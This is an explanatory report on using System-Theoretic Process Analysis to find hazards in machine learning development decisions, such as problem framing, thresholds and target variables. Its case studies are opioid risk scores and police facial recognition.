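# Hazard analysis of machine learning development decisions, from problem framing to success metrics

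## What hazard analysis is and how it differs from testing a model

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which people work out, before anyone is harmed, which states of a system could lead to harm and what they must control to prevent those states. Engineers have used it for decades on aircraft, chemical plants, nuclear power stations and medical devices, but only recently on machine learning. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Before the program exists, the team building it must decide what problem to work on, what the model should predict, which records to use and how to tell whether the result is good enough. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) tried hazard analysis on two such systems, a score that rates patients for misuse of prescription drugs and a facial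 recognition system for criminal investigations. They argue that researchers assess a model's safety almost entirely by measuring the model, whereas the harms that worry people arise from the model together with the doctors, police officers, patients and suspects around it.

### Loss, hazard and control

A loss is an outcome that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. For a car on a motorway, that could be a death, an injury or a wrecked car. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as the car being too close to the one in front. Control is whatever keeps the car out of that state. The driver watches the gap, which engineers call feedback, and presses the brake, which they call a control action. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), uses "control" very broadly. It includes regulation, insurance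 and workplace culture because they constrain what people do.

Hazard analysis separates hazards from losses because designers control only some of the conditions that lead to a loss. Drivers who follow too closely usually get home safely, because a crash also requires conditions outside the car, such as a wet road and a car ahead that brakes hard. The car's designer cannot control the rain or the other driver but can influence the gap between the cars, so the analyst defines the hazard as too small a gap. Brake failure is one cause of this hazard, and an analyst who records it as the hazard itself will easily overlook other causes, such as a distracted driver.

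Losses can include more than death and injury. For a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves opioids, *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) lists death and serious injury, unrelieved pain, and the loss of confidential patient information. The term can therefore also cover a wrongful arrest or unequal access to care. These are examples of social and ethical risk, the risk of harm to people or society such as discrimination, exclusion or loss of privacy. Social and ethical risk includes harm from a system that works exactly as its designers intended.

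### Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

Engineers long pursued safety through reliability, making each part less likely to fail and adding spares so that a single failure would do less damage. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that this cannot be enough for some systems, those with both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when faults in different places combine in ways that operators can neither foresee nor quickly understand. Coupling is tight when a fault spreads before anyone can isolate it. A dam has tight coupling but simple interactions, so people can see why it broke even if they could not have stopped it. A university has complex interactions, but its loose coupling leaves time to sort out problems. A nuclear plant has both complex interactions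 and tight coupling, so Perrow concluded that accidents there are "normal", meaning inherent in the system, however rare. Spares and fail-safes do not cure the problem and sometimes make it worse, because they add interactions.

Perrow's accidents still begin when something breaks. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. Leveson and Thomas give an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device disabled the cars on the ferries because the ferries moved them with their engines off. Tow trucks had to haul the cars ashore and the ferry service stopped, although no part in any of the cars had broken.

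The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 was an accident of the same kind. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket carried two identical units for measuring its position and movement, and their software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. One routine in that software served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the routine produced a number too large for the space the programmers had allotted. The specification required a unit to shut down on any such error. Both units, which the Board described as "still healthy", therefore shut down, the back-up a fraction of a second before the active one. The main computer then treated an error code as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit, and the rocket broke up.

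The Board explained why testing had missed the error. The supplier had tested the units rigorously against conditions such as heat and vibration, but nobody had tested them on the flight path of Ariane 5, because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the units' specification. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. The mistake was therefore made earlier, in deciding what the units had to handle, and every test that followed the specification also omitted the flight path.

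Engineers had identified the possible failure before both this accident and the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, so Jatho and colleagues go too far in citing the two as evidence that methods confined to components cannot foresee such failures. Ariane's engineers had found seven variables in the code that might cause this error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that caused the accident, because they mistakenly reasoned that its value could not grow large enough to cause the error. Before the Mars landing, according to the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a team of more than 50 senior experts had drawn up a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through the events that could cause it. The tree included the probable cause of the loss, a false touchdown signal that shut the engines off too early,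 but the contractor's description of the software reassured the team. In both projects, people accepted an untested assumption that made the danger they had identified look harmless.

### Starting from parts and starting from losses

In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a team lists the parts of a machine or the steps of a process, works out how each could fail and what would follow, and scores the failures so that the worst get attention first. This suits equipment that wears out or breaks. Leveson and Thomas point out that methods of this type assume that parts operate independently, that each behaves the same alone as it does within the whole, that no feedback loops run between them, and that an analyst can study their interactions in pairs and add up the results. A hydraulic pump comes close to meeting those conditions, but a risk score violates them once doctors change what they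 prescribe because of it and the new prescriptions enter the records used to produce later scores. The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a related method from the chemical industry, takes a team through a plant section by section, using guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to help its members think of departures from the intended design.

STPA begins with losses, the outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. Analysts then work down through a diagram of who controls what to the decisions and commands that could let a hazard arise. Leveson (2013) says STPA has the same goal as all hazard analysis, which is to find the scenarios that lead to hazards so that people can eliminate or control them. But STPA is based on systems theory, while the older methods are based on reliability theory. Because the analysis starts from a loss and doesn't require any part to have broken, it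 can identify a decision that competent people made and carried out correctly. In the handbook's introduction, Leveson also claims that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. However, Leveson developed STPA herself, and she supports this claim by pointing to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method.

An analysis that starts from losses also covers harm that nobody would call an accident. According to a *Book Review* of his work, Perrow included accidents at refineries but excluded the greenhouse gases from burning fuel, because those emissions are diffuse and happen by design. Much of the harm people fear from machine learning is more like those emissions, since a score can steadily disadvantage one group of patients without any malfunction.

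### What a test of a model measures

A team that builds a prescription-drug score starts with training data, the past records of many patients. It picks one recorded quantity as the target variable for the model to predict, such as whether a patient later showed some recorded sign of misuse. Training then adjusts the model to minimise or maximise an objective function, a formula that typically sums up how far the predictions are from the recorded targets. (Machine learning practitioners often call this formula a "loss function", but in safety engineering a "loss" means harm to people.) The finished model gives each patient a score, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a patient. A flagged patient who does not have the problem is a false positive, and an unflagged patient who does have it is a false negative.

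Jatho and colleagues cite Kilby's research on models built on the same kinds of data as the scores widely used in the United States. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true cases, and these made up 37% of all true cases. If the threshold were set to flag the top 1% of 100,000 patients, those rates would give roughly the following counts.

| | Has the problem | Does not have it | Total |
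|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 110 (true positives) | 890 (false positives) | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 187 (false negatives) | 98,813 (true negatives) | 99,000 |
| Total | 297 | 99,703 | 100,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged patients who are true cases, is 110 / (110 + 890), or 11%. Recall, the share of true cases that the system flags, is 110 / (110 + 187), or 37%. A lower threshold would flag more people, which would usually reduce precision and would either raise recall or leave it unchanged. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is (110 + 98,813) / 100,000, or 98.9%. A system that flagged nobody would have a higher accuracy, 99.7%, because so few patients have the problem.

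A small error rate also produces many errors when a system is used on many people. Jatho and colleagues calculate that a facial recognition system with 99.9% accuracy would misidentify about 5,400 people if someone ran it on each of roughly 5.4 million adults in New York City. The calculation is illustrative and assumes one search per adult. A developer who reports only the accuracy percentage doesn't show how many people would be misidentified.

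Even the full table can't show whether the drug score is dangerous, because that depends on what people do with a flag, which the test data do not contain. Suppose a flag leads a doctor to spend ten more minutes with the patient. The 890 false positives then result in some lost time and perhaps some embarrassment. If pharmacists instead respond to a flag by refusing to fill the prescription, the same 890 people may go without pain relief, and Jatho and colleagues warn that patients who cannot get treatment through ordinary channels may turn to more desperate and dangerous behaviour. Precision and recall are the same in both cases.

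Testing a model also assumes that the metric is the right one. Precision and recall measure agreement with the target variable, so if the team chose a target that poorly represents what people care about, the scores can improve while the harm grows. Patients missing from the records are not counted at all. Similarly, the Ariane supplier tested thoroughly, but against a specification from which other people had omitted the flight path.

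Testing is still necessary, and Jatho and colleagues do not call measurements of the model unhelpful. An analyst who has identified a wrongly refused prescription as a hazard needs the error rates to judge how often it will occur. Another team can also rerun the tests and compare the numbers. A hazard analysis depends much more on who takes part, and Jatho and colleagues concede that the knowledge of the experts on the team limits what STPA can find.

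Engineers know how to treat a brake or a valve as something that needs control. Jatho and colleagues make the less obvious proposal that engineers can treat a meeting in which a team chooses a target variable the same way, with the development team as the controller and its decisions as the control actions. The proposal holds up only if an analyst can trace hazards, including those that lead to social and ethical losses, back to decisions the team makes before there is a model to test, and can find problems that a careful team would otherwise have missed.

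## How STPA treats a development team as a controller

In STPA, a controller is anyone or anything that makes decisions to keep a process within limits, such as a circuit, a pilot or a company department. Leveson and Thomas describe all controllers with the same loop of control actions and feedback. Each controller has a process model (its beliefs about the process) and a control algorithm (how it chooses an action given those beliefs). In a person, the process model is a mental model, and training, procedures and experience shape the control algorithm.

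A wrong process model can make a working controller dangerous. Leveson and Thomas describe a computer that brakes an aircraft after landing. While the system is preventing a skid, the wheel speed signal can briefly fall to zero. The computer may then treat the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake, although the aircraft is still rolling and nothing has broken.

A team that develops a facial recognition system fits this loop too. Its control actions are decisions, such as which photographs to train on and how alike two faces must be before the system reports a match. Its feedback includes test results and reports from the police who use the system. Its process model is what the members believe about the photographs, the police and the people in the database. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA to AI, lists four conditions for control. The controller needs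 a goal, actions that can move the process towards it, current information about the process, and an understanding of how the process responds. A development team has goals and actions, but it may well lack information. It will not learn that a match led to a wrongful arrest unless somebody arranges for the police to report it.

In STPA, a controller may not always be obeyed. Air traffic controllers have authority over pilots, but pilots can disobey an instruction when safety requires it. Similarly, a police force can ignore a setting that developers recommend, so an analyst has to consider what would happen if it did.

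Engineers had put development teams into STPA diagrams before Jatho and colleagues did. Thomas's 2020 slides include an engineering team in the control structure of a self-driving car programme, along with managers, test planners, safety engineers and safety drivers. Jatho and colleagues went into more detail, analysing a team's decisions one by one.

### The four steps

Each step of STPA uses the results of the earlier ones. Analysts also revise earlier steps when a later step shows that they left out a hazard or some feedback.

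| Step | What analysts start from | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Stakeholders and what they value | Losses, hazards and constraints on the system |
| 2. Model the control structure | The constraints, and knowledge of who decides what | A diagram of controllers, controlled processes, control actions and feedback |
| 3. Identify unsafe control actions | Each control action in the diagram, and the hazards | Unsafe control actions, and constraints on each controller |
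| 4. Identify loss scenarios | The unsafe control actions and the diagram | Causes, and from these the requirements, design changes and tests |

In the first step, analysts ask stakeholders what they value and turn each value into a loss. They then decide which parts of the system its designers can influence, and list the hazards within that boundary. Leveson and Thomas want each hazard to include the system, the condition to prevent and the losses that could follow, and they advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. They also discourage using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because readers can't tell from "unsafe flight", for example, what to prevent.

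Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance apart. Analysts can also add a constraint on what must happen if the aircraft come too close anyway, such as detecting the problem and preventing a collision.

In the second step, analysts divide the work of meeting these constraints among the controllers. To carry out each responsibility, a controller must take certain actions, and it needs information to choose them. For example, a brake computer responsible for preventing skids needs feedback such as wheel speed to detect when the aircraft is skidding. In the finished diagram, controllers with more authority appear higher, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback.

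Drawing the diagram can reveal a problem before any further analysis, such as feedback going to people who cannot act on it. A facial recognition company would have this problem if complaints about false matches went to a support desk that could neither change the system nor reach its engineers.

In the third step, analysts examine each control action for ways it could lead to a hazard, and in the fourth they work out why that might happen. Leveson and Thomas say that the second and third steps are the same whether the analysis concerns safety, privacy or some other property. So in principle analysts can use a method built for aircraft to look for discrimination, if they list discrimination among the losses at the start.

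### How to write an unsafe control action

A well-formed unsafe control action has five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and a link to a hazard. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a car's computer (source) that provides (type) a command to shift into park (control action) while the vehicle is moving (context). A code at the end identifies the hazard.

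The context matters most, because engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe. Shifting into park, for example, is harmless in a stationary car. Leveson and Thomas warn against two common errors in describing the context. Some analysts replace it with the result, as in "provides the brake command resulting in a collision", which doesn't specify when the command must not occur. Others describe what the controller wrongly believes, but the context should be the actual state of the world. The mistaken belief is a cause and belongs in the fourth step.

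According to Leveson and Thomas, a control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller may (1) fail to give it, (2) give it in a situation where that is dangerous, (3) give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or (4) if the action lasts for some time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. They count too much or too little of an action, such as too little braking, under the second category. They claim that the four categories are provably complete. But analysts have to think of the dangerous situations themselves, so they can consider all four categories and still miss an unsafe control action.

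Jatho and colleagues say they modified this rubric slightly. They do not explain how, but their tables show that they removed the category for stopping too soon or continuing too long, and gave "too much or too little" a separate column. This suits most development decisions. For example, a team sets a threshold at one moment, so the duration of that action matters little, but the threshold can easily be too high or too low.

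Some of a team's work does continue over time, however, and the modified rubric has no obvious place for monitoring that ends too soon, for example when a company moves its engineers to another product. An analyst could record this as a failure to monitor, or could treat the decision to stop monitoring as a separate control action, as Leveson and Thomas do when a system has separate commands to start and stop braking.

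Reversing an unsafe control action gives a constraint on the controller. Thomas provides templates for these constraints in his 2020 slides, such as "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E", where CMD means "command". For the car, this template gives "The computer shall not provide the command to shift into park when the vehicle is moving".

### How to explain why it would happen

A constraint does not keep itself, so in the fourth step analysts ask what could cause a controller to break it. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons:

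- The controller itself fails, as when a computer loses power.
- Its control algorithm is flawed, or has become unsuitable because conditions changed.
- Another controller gives it an unsafe instruction.
- Its process model is wrong because feedback was missing, late or incorrect, or because it misinterpreted correct feedback.

All of these causes except physical failure apply readily to a development team. The team may choose its settings by a procedure that considers only accuracy, a manager may order the team to release the system before testing is finished, or team members may wrongly believe that their test photographs resemble the ones police will use.

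Analysts must also consider safe control actions that nobody carries out properly. For example, a team might put a correct warning in the manual, but the hazard can still arise if no investigator reads it.

Writing these scenarios depends more on the analyst's imagination than filling in the columns of the third step does. In his 2023 slides, Thomas tried to give scenarios a formal structure like the one for unsafe control actions. He wanted to help beginners who get stuck, make gaps easier to find and make the results depend less on who does the analysis. His approach starts with a few broad scenarios, whereas in the handbook analysts work backwards from each unsafe control action to its causes.

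### The facial recognition study

In the facial recognition system that Jatho and colleagues analysed, an investigator submits a photograph of an unknown suspect, called a probe photo. The system converts the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for faces in a database and returns the people whose faces match most closely. The investigator then decides whether to pursue any of them.

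Four machine learning researchers and one STPA expert carried out the analysis. Four of the five had also worked on the earlier study of the prescription-drug score, on a team that included a sociologist. Jatho and colleagues say the sociologist's contribution helped both studies. The analysis team had no direct access to the version of the system that police use, or to its data. They worked from patents, company descriptions, legal requirements, government testimony and technical documentation, and asked for limited access to the system to evaluate it.

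The study describes its system as "notional", and its account of how the developers work is also a general model of machine learning development. The study can therefore show which decisions could be dangerous in a system like this one, but not that the developers of any particular system made those decisions badly.

The team divided the losses into those that individuals suffer and those that only make sense for society as a whole. The five individual losses are:

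- life or physical safety, including freedom from harassment
- opportunity, such as a job lost after a wrongful arrest
- time, money and effort
- confidence in the justice system
- privacy or autonomy

The four societal losses are justice, public resources, opportunity for a population or demographic group, and privacy, including the perception of living under surveillance. Jatho and colleagues found that the smaller lists were easier to work with and that the two kinds of loss concerned different parts of the system. Dividing the losses also keeps analysts from considering only identifiable victims, since constant surveillance could harm a society even if the police never arrested the wrong person.

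The team then identified 21 hazards and linked each to one or more of the nine losses. They linked a false match, in which the system pairs a photograph with the wrong person, to seven losses, and a false non-match, in which it misses the right person, to four. Other hazards include a wrongly issued warrant, an investigator's unjustified confidence in the results, and performance that varies across demographic groups.

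The list has twenty-one hazards, at least twice as many as Leveson and Thomas advise, and some of them are causes by the handbook's definition. "Operator Error / Training Deficiency" resembles the handbook's example of this mistake, in which a distracted operator is listed as a hazard. Mislabelled photographs are better understood as one cause of false matches. Listing causes alongside the hazards they produce makes it harder to see which hazards matter most, although the entries still describe problems a developer would want to know about.

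The control structure has two sides, with the facial recognition algorithm at the bottom of both. On one side are the people who operate the system, and on the other are the people who develop it. Jatho and colleagues concentrated on the development side, where the development team is the controller of three loops:

- **Problem framing and data decisions** cover what problem the system should solve, what counts as success and which photographs it uses.
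- **Modelling decisions** cover the design of the model, how the team trains it and how alike two faces must be to count as a match.
- **Deployment, observation and audit** cover the decision to release the system, and monitoring and correcting it afterwards.

The tables contain 16 control actions across these loops, and Jatho and colleagues report 32 unsafe control actions in total. One of them is failing to provide success metrics that consider social and ethical impacts.

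On the development side, the controlled processes are three phases of work. This is a little awkward because a phase called "modelling decisions" consists of the team's own decisions. Rismani and colleagues distinguish controller from controlled process more clearly in one case study, where a data processing team is the controller and the dataset is what it controls. They also show several teams separately. Jatho and colleagues represent all the developers as one controller, so their diagram cannot show a communication failure between the people who collect the data and the people who build the model.

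### From one modelling decision to a requirement

The team makes five decisions in the modelling loop. It chooses how complex the model should be, what objective function to train it with, whether to add altered copies of photographs to the training data, and what defences to build against people who try to evade recognition. Fifth, it chooses a recommended threshold and k, the maximum number of candidates the system returns.

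Jatho and colleagues write that a threshold or k that is too low could lead to many false non-matches, while one that is too high could lead to many false matches. This is correct for k, but it is correct for the threshold only if the system measures the distance between faces. Many systems could instead use a similarity score, where a larger number means a closer resemblance, which would reverse the two effects. A developer who misread the entry could make false matches more common while trying to prevent them.

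The entry also lacks a context, an important one being the size of the database. Suppose that at a certain distance threshold the system wrongly accepts one in every 100,000 comparisons between different people. The expected number of wrong candidates per search is about f × N, where f is this false match rate and N is the number of people in the database. With 10,000 people, this is 0.1, or about one wrong candidate in every ten searches. With 10 million people, it is 100 per search. A team that tested only on the smaller database would have little reason to worry.

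An analyst could write the full unsafe control action as "the development team recommends too high a distance threshold when the police will search a database much larger than the test database, which leads to false matches." Reversing this gives the constraint that the team must not recommend a threshold that produces more than an agreed number of wrong candidates per search of the database the police use.

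The analyst then asks why a competent team might break this constraint, or why a hazard might arise even if the team keeps it. Each answer suggests a requirement.

| Loss scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The team does not know how large the police database is. | The police shall report the size before first use and after any large increase. |
| The team always chooses the threshold with the highest test accuracy. | The team shall choose a threshold that keeps f × N below the agreed limit. |
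| The team recommends a safe threshold, but an investigator loosens it after a search finds nobody. | The software shall record the change and require a supervisor's approval. |

Only the middle requirement concerns how the developers set the threshold. The others concern what the police tell the developers and what investigators may change, so a better algorithm would not satisfy them.

Making the threshold stricter reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so the team also needs a limit on how often the system may miss the right person. Sometimes no threshold will satisfy both limits. The team must then improve the model, search a smaller database or decline to offer the system for this use. STPA does not set the limits. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" where a number belongs in their own constraints, and someone with the authority to decide how many false matches are acceptable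 has to supply that number.

The choice of k creates a separate danger. A system that always returns the 20 closest faces, with no threshold, will return 20 wrong faces when the perpetrator isn't in the database. Testing only with probe photos that have a true match in the database can't reveal this problem. Jatho and colleagues list the perpetrator's absence from the database as a hazard. A suitable requirement would be that the system return an empty list when no face is close enough.

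Each of these requirements traces back to a loss through a loss scenario, an unsafe control action and a hazard. If an engineer later proposes removing the supervisor's approval because it slows investigations, colleagues can see that it was meant to prevent false matches and the wrongful arrests that may follow.

Jatho and colleagues do not take any of their entries this far. They fairly describe the completed tables as "scaffolding" for requirements, since some entries contain little more than the point that omitting a decision can be hazardous. Rismani and colleagues also exclude writing requirements from the scope of their guideline. Neither study therefore shows what happens when a development team tries to work under requirements from an analysis.

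Jatho and colleagues also say that their analysis produces scenarios "mechanically". Their example is a scenario in which police arrest an innocent person who resembles the suspect after a witness wrongly confirms the match. The rubric requires analysts to consider whether a threshold could be too high, but it doesn't mention that the size of the database matters. A team that didn't know this could fill in the same column and miss the problem.

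### What PHASE changes for AI

Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), a guideline by Rismani and colleagues, keeps the four steps of STPA but changes how analysts interpret them. The lead author developed it by analysing three systems, and the co-authors reviewed the analyses. She also compared the hazards with published research and the views of experts.

One change is that Rismani and colleagues ask analysts to consider a wider range of losses: safety losses such as death, performance losses such as wasted time or damaged reputation, and sociotechnical losses such as injustice or loss of privacy. To find the sociotechnical losses, analysts can consult regulations, the people affected and a published classification of harms. The STPA handbook already allows all of these losses, but PHASE makes analysts less likely to stop after listing deaths and injuries.

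In the storyboarding case, artists use text-to-image models to plan videos. Rismani and colleagues interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants, including artists and experts in developing such models. They identified losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. None of these is a loss of life or property, so an analyst looking only for conventional accidents would have missed them.

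Listing more losses is not enough to reveal social and ethical risks if the hazards remain narrow. The second case is an experimental system for people with diabetes, in which an algorithm decides how much insulin a pump should deliver. The algorithm uses reinforcement learning, meaning it learns from the results of its own actions. When Rismani and colleagues analyzed how the algorithm is put into the device, they listed two hazards, too large a dose and too small a dose. They found 17 unsafe control actions, none directly related to social or ethical risk.

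That result follows partly from the choice of hazards, because every unsafe control action has to lead to one of them. In the same case study, Rismani and colleagues note that clinical trials often exclude people who are from minority populations or have several illnesses, so the standard doses may suit them less well. If the case study had listed less accurate dosing for these groups as a hazard, the researchers would have had a reason to ask which development decisions could cause it.

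PHASE also changes where analysts draw the system boundary. Rismani and colleagues draw it around a process, such as collecting data, developing the model or using its output, because developers can control the data and the design but have little control over what a model learns from them. For the storyboarding tools, they drew it around the creation and distribution of a particular storyboard, where people can control the text they enter, the filters that block harmful images and the decision to publish. They rejected "use of the demo" because it was too vague to show who could control a hazard.

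The third case, an early warning system for sepsis in premature babies, shows this kind of boundary and another change. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors find hard to recognise early because its signs resemble those of other conditions. A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a model to warn doctors before they would otherwise suspect it. At the time of the analysis, the system was running in the background for research, and doctors were not using its output.

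When analyzing data collection, Rismani and colleagues identified the hazard that the training data might include information that exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model could score well on past records by relying on the fact that a doctor had ordered a particular test. The high score would not reveal that the model warns doctors only after they already suspect sepsis, which defeats the model's purpose.

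When the analysis covers clinical use, the warning system's place in the control diagram depends on hospital policy. If doctors may ignore an alarm, they are the controllers and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system becomes a controller of the doctors. In PHASE, analysts therefore draw different diagrams for different conditions of use.

Whether analysts treat the alarm as a control action or as feedback may affect how they assign responsibility more than which hazards they find. Leveson and Thomas say that a mistake about who controls whom usually has little effect on the results. An analyst who treats the alarm as a control action will consider a late alarm in STPA's third step, and one who treats it as feedback will consider it in the fourth. But only a diagram that shows the hospital's policy makes clear that a doctor who follows a false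 alarm may have had no choice.

The last major change concerns systems whose abilities develop over time. Rismani and colleagues add loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or a wider range of uses makes existing safeguards inadequate. For example, a new version of an image model may be able to produce harmful pictures that the old version could not, and a filter designed for the old version may let them through. They say that conventional STPA does not typically consider such scenarios because analysts apply it to systems with fixed capabilities. The idea is not entirely new, since Leveson and Thomas include control algorithms that become inadequate as conditions change.

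The third step needed the fewest changes. Rismani and colleagues found unsafe control actions that came from malfunctions, poor design decisions, misuse, and communication failures between teams. In the storyboarding case, developers might set the threshold of a safety filter so loosely that it allows harmful images. One possible cause is that the employee responsible for safety requirements had no time to review the dataset before the launch. Changing the threshold would fix that filter, but the mistake could recur in the next product if managers still set launch dates that left no time for review.

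## Defining the problem and choosing what the model predicts

Before a team can set a threshold, it has to decide what the model's output should measure. Problem framing covers the decisions that turn a practical aim, such as fewer deaths from opioid overdoses, into a formula that a computer can minimise. A mistake in framing is hard to notice later, because the team measures the finished model against the target it chose.

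### From an aim to a formula

The team first writes a problem statement specifying who will use the model and for which decision. It then chooses a target variable from the available records and an objective function that determines how errors are weighted during training. Each step could introduce flaws into, for example, a score that doctors consult before prescribing opioids.

| Step | Possible choice | How it can go wrong |
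|---|---|---|
| From aim to problem statement | "Find patients at high risk of overdose" | The doctor needs to know whether a prescription makes this patient safer, which is a different question. |
| From problem statement to target variable | Whether the patient later received medicine for opioid addiction | Addicted patients who never get treatment count as healthy. |
| From target variable to objective function | Prediction error, with every patient counted equally | A missed case counts the same as a false alarm, although the harms differ. |

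Many models with a yes-or-no target minimise a formula called cross-entropy, which a team can adjust with a weight:

C = −Σ [w · y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

For each patient, y is 1 if the records show the outcome and 0 otherwise, and p is the model's predicted probability of the outcome. The weight w sets how heavily the formula penalises a low p when y is 1. A team that worries more about missed cases than false alarms can raise w above 1.

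Raising w also inflates the model's predictions. If a patient's true chance of the outcome is q, the value of p that minimises the formula is wq / (wq + 1 − q). When w is 1, this equals q. When w is 10 and the true chance is 0.3%, it is 2.9%, almost ten times the true chance. A doctor who read that number as a probability would greatly overestimate the patient's risk, so the team would have to convert the scores back or make clear that they are not probabilities. Jatho and colleagues mention reweighting in the facial recognition study as one way to match the objective function to its purpose, but they do not mention this side effect.

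### The analysis of the prescription-drug score

Prescription drug monitoring programmes in the United States are state databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. Doctors and pharmacists consult them before prescribing or dispensing opioids. Jatho and colleagues found that 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) used a machine learning score as a major part of their programme. A 2022 workshop paper on the same case study, *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, set out to test whether STPA could identify social and ethical risks in such a score and lead to design changes that reduce them.

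The team began with 30 losses, from a patient's death to a doctor's higher insurance costs, and grouped them into five types:

- death, injury or disability, including untreated pain
- unequal benefits and harms between groups
- social and economic injury, such as a damaged reputation or lost work
- worse healthcare, including doctors abandoning patients
- pressure towards crime or unsafe treatment

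They then identified 11 hazards, including prescribing too much or too little, scores that are too high or too low, a leaked score, and patients who give up on the medical system. They analysed two of the seven main control loops they drew, and found four unsafe control actions in the loop where the score informs a patient's care and nine in the loop where developers define the problem and prepare the data.

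One of the four involves a missing score, which the system replaces with zero. A doctor could take the zero to mean low risk and prescribe opioids to someone vulnerable to addiction. Testing the model's predictions would not reveal this problem, because the model made no prediction for that patient.

In the development loop, Jatho and colleagues link the choice of objective function to 10 of the 11 hazards, all except the leaked score. This supports their view that an early technical decision can affect almost everything that happens to patients. But they link the choices of dataset and input variables to the same 10 hazards, so the table does not help a team decide which of the three to examine first. They link problem definition to only three hazards: scores that are too high, scores that are too low, and biased data. That seems too few, because a badly defined problem usually leads to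 a badly chosen objective function and therefore to the hazards linked to that choice.

The entry for the objective function also lacks a context, so it doesn't specify which objectives would be dangerous. Jatho and colleagues give an example in their findings, where they say that the programmes' stated goals were to reduce opioid use disorder and prevent overdoses, but developers had optimised the score to minimise drug diversion (the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs). If so, the score could meet its objective and still harm patients. For example, someone in chronic pain who sees several doctors may have records like those of someone who collects pills to sell. Refusing both would reduce diversion, but the patient in pain might then buy street drugs and overdose.

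Jatho and colleagues say the first steps of STPA exposed this mismatch, whereas earlier researchers needed substantial work to find it, but they acknowledge that the mismatch was already known. A team that has read about a problem can easily include it in an analysis, so the case study does not show that STPA would have revealed the mismatch to a team that didn't already know about it.

### What the developers trained the score to predict

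The claim about diversion does not fit what is now known about NarxCare, the most widely used product, sold by Bamboo Health. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company published technical documentation in September 2023, after the STPA study appeared. The documentation describes a model trained on more than 5,000 people who died of unintentional overdoses and 500,000 patients who did not. Training material for users also gives overdose death as the target. *Overdose Risk Score*, a tutorial on the Texas programme's website, describes a study of overdose deaths in Ohio in 2014, and *Explain the Overdose Risk Score*, a sheet from the Nevada programme, gives the number of deaths in that study as 1,687.

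Jatho and colleagues had some of this evidence, since they quote state manuals that describe key variables as "predictive of unintentional overdose death". They modelled their system on the scores that states use, and the target they name is probably incorrect for NarxCare's overdose score. No document can prove it incorrect for their own system, because that system is notional.

Diversion is closer to the purpose of the databases. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* says the programmes allowed prescribers, pharmacists and law enforcement to look up individual patients for signs of drug-seeking. NarxCare also displays three other numbers, called Narx Scores, for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, these rank a patient's use of each type of drug against that of other patients in the state's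 database. The scores have no target variable, so a pharmacist who treats a high rank as a sign of misuse is mistaking it for a prediction.

The framing problem remains even if the model is trained on overdose deaths, because its score measures how closely a patient's prescription history resembles the histories of people who died. A doctor deciding whether to renew a prescription needs to compare what would happen to this patient with and without it. Someone taking a high dose for severe pain may resemble the people who died and still be safer with the prescription than without it.

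An analyst could write this as an unsafe control action: "the development team trains the score on overdose deaths when doctors will use it to decide whether to stop a prescription, which leads to under-prescribing and abandonment." A team that responded to the STPA study by replacing diversion with overdose deaths as the prediction target would still take this action.

Descriptions of the score also differ on what problem it solves. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) presents informed prescribing as part of the response to the opioid epidemic. The Texas tutorial describes the score as the risk of unintentional overdose death. In its FAQ, Bamboo Health says the score "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose, and that nobody should refuse or provide medication because of the score alone. A doctor who had seen only the tutorial would have good reason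 to use the score as a forecast of overdose death.

### How the choice of outcome affects the error rates

The error rates that Jatho and colleagues take from Kilby are for yet another outcome, opioid use disorder. Among 100,000 patients, 297 have the disorder. Flagging the top 1% finds 110 of them, compared with about three if 1,000 patients were flagged at random, but about eight of every nine flags are wrong. In Northeastern University's *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score*, Kilby compares the task to finding "a needle in a haystack". When a condition is rare, most flags are wrong unless the model has an extremely low false positive rate.

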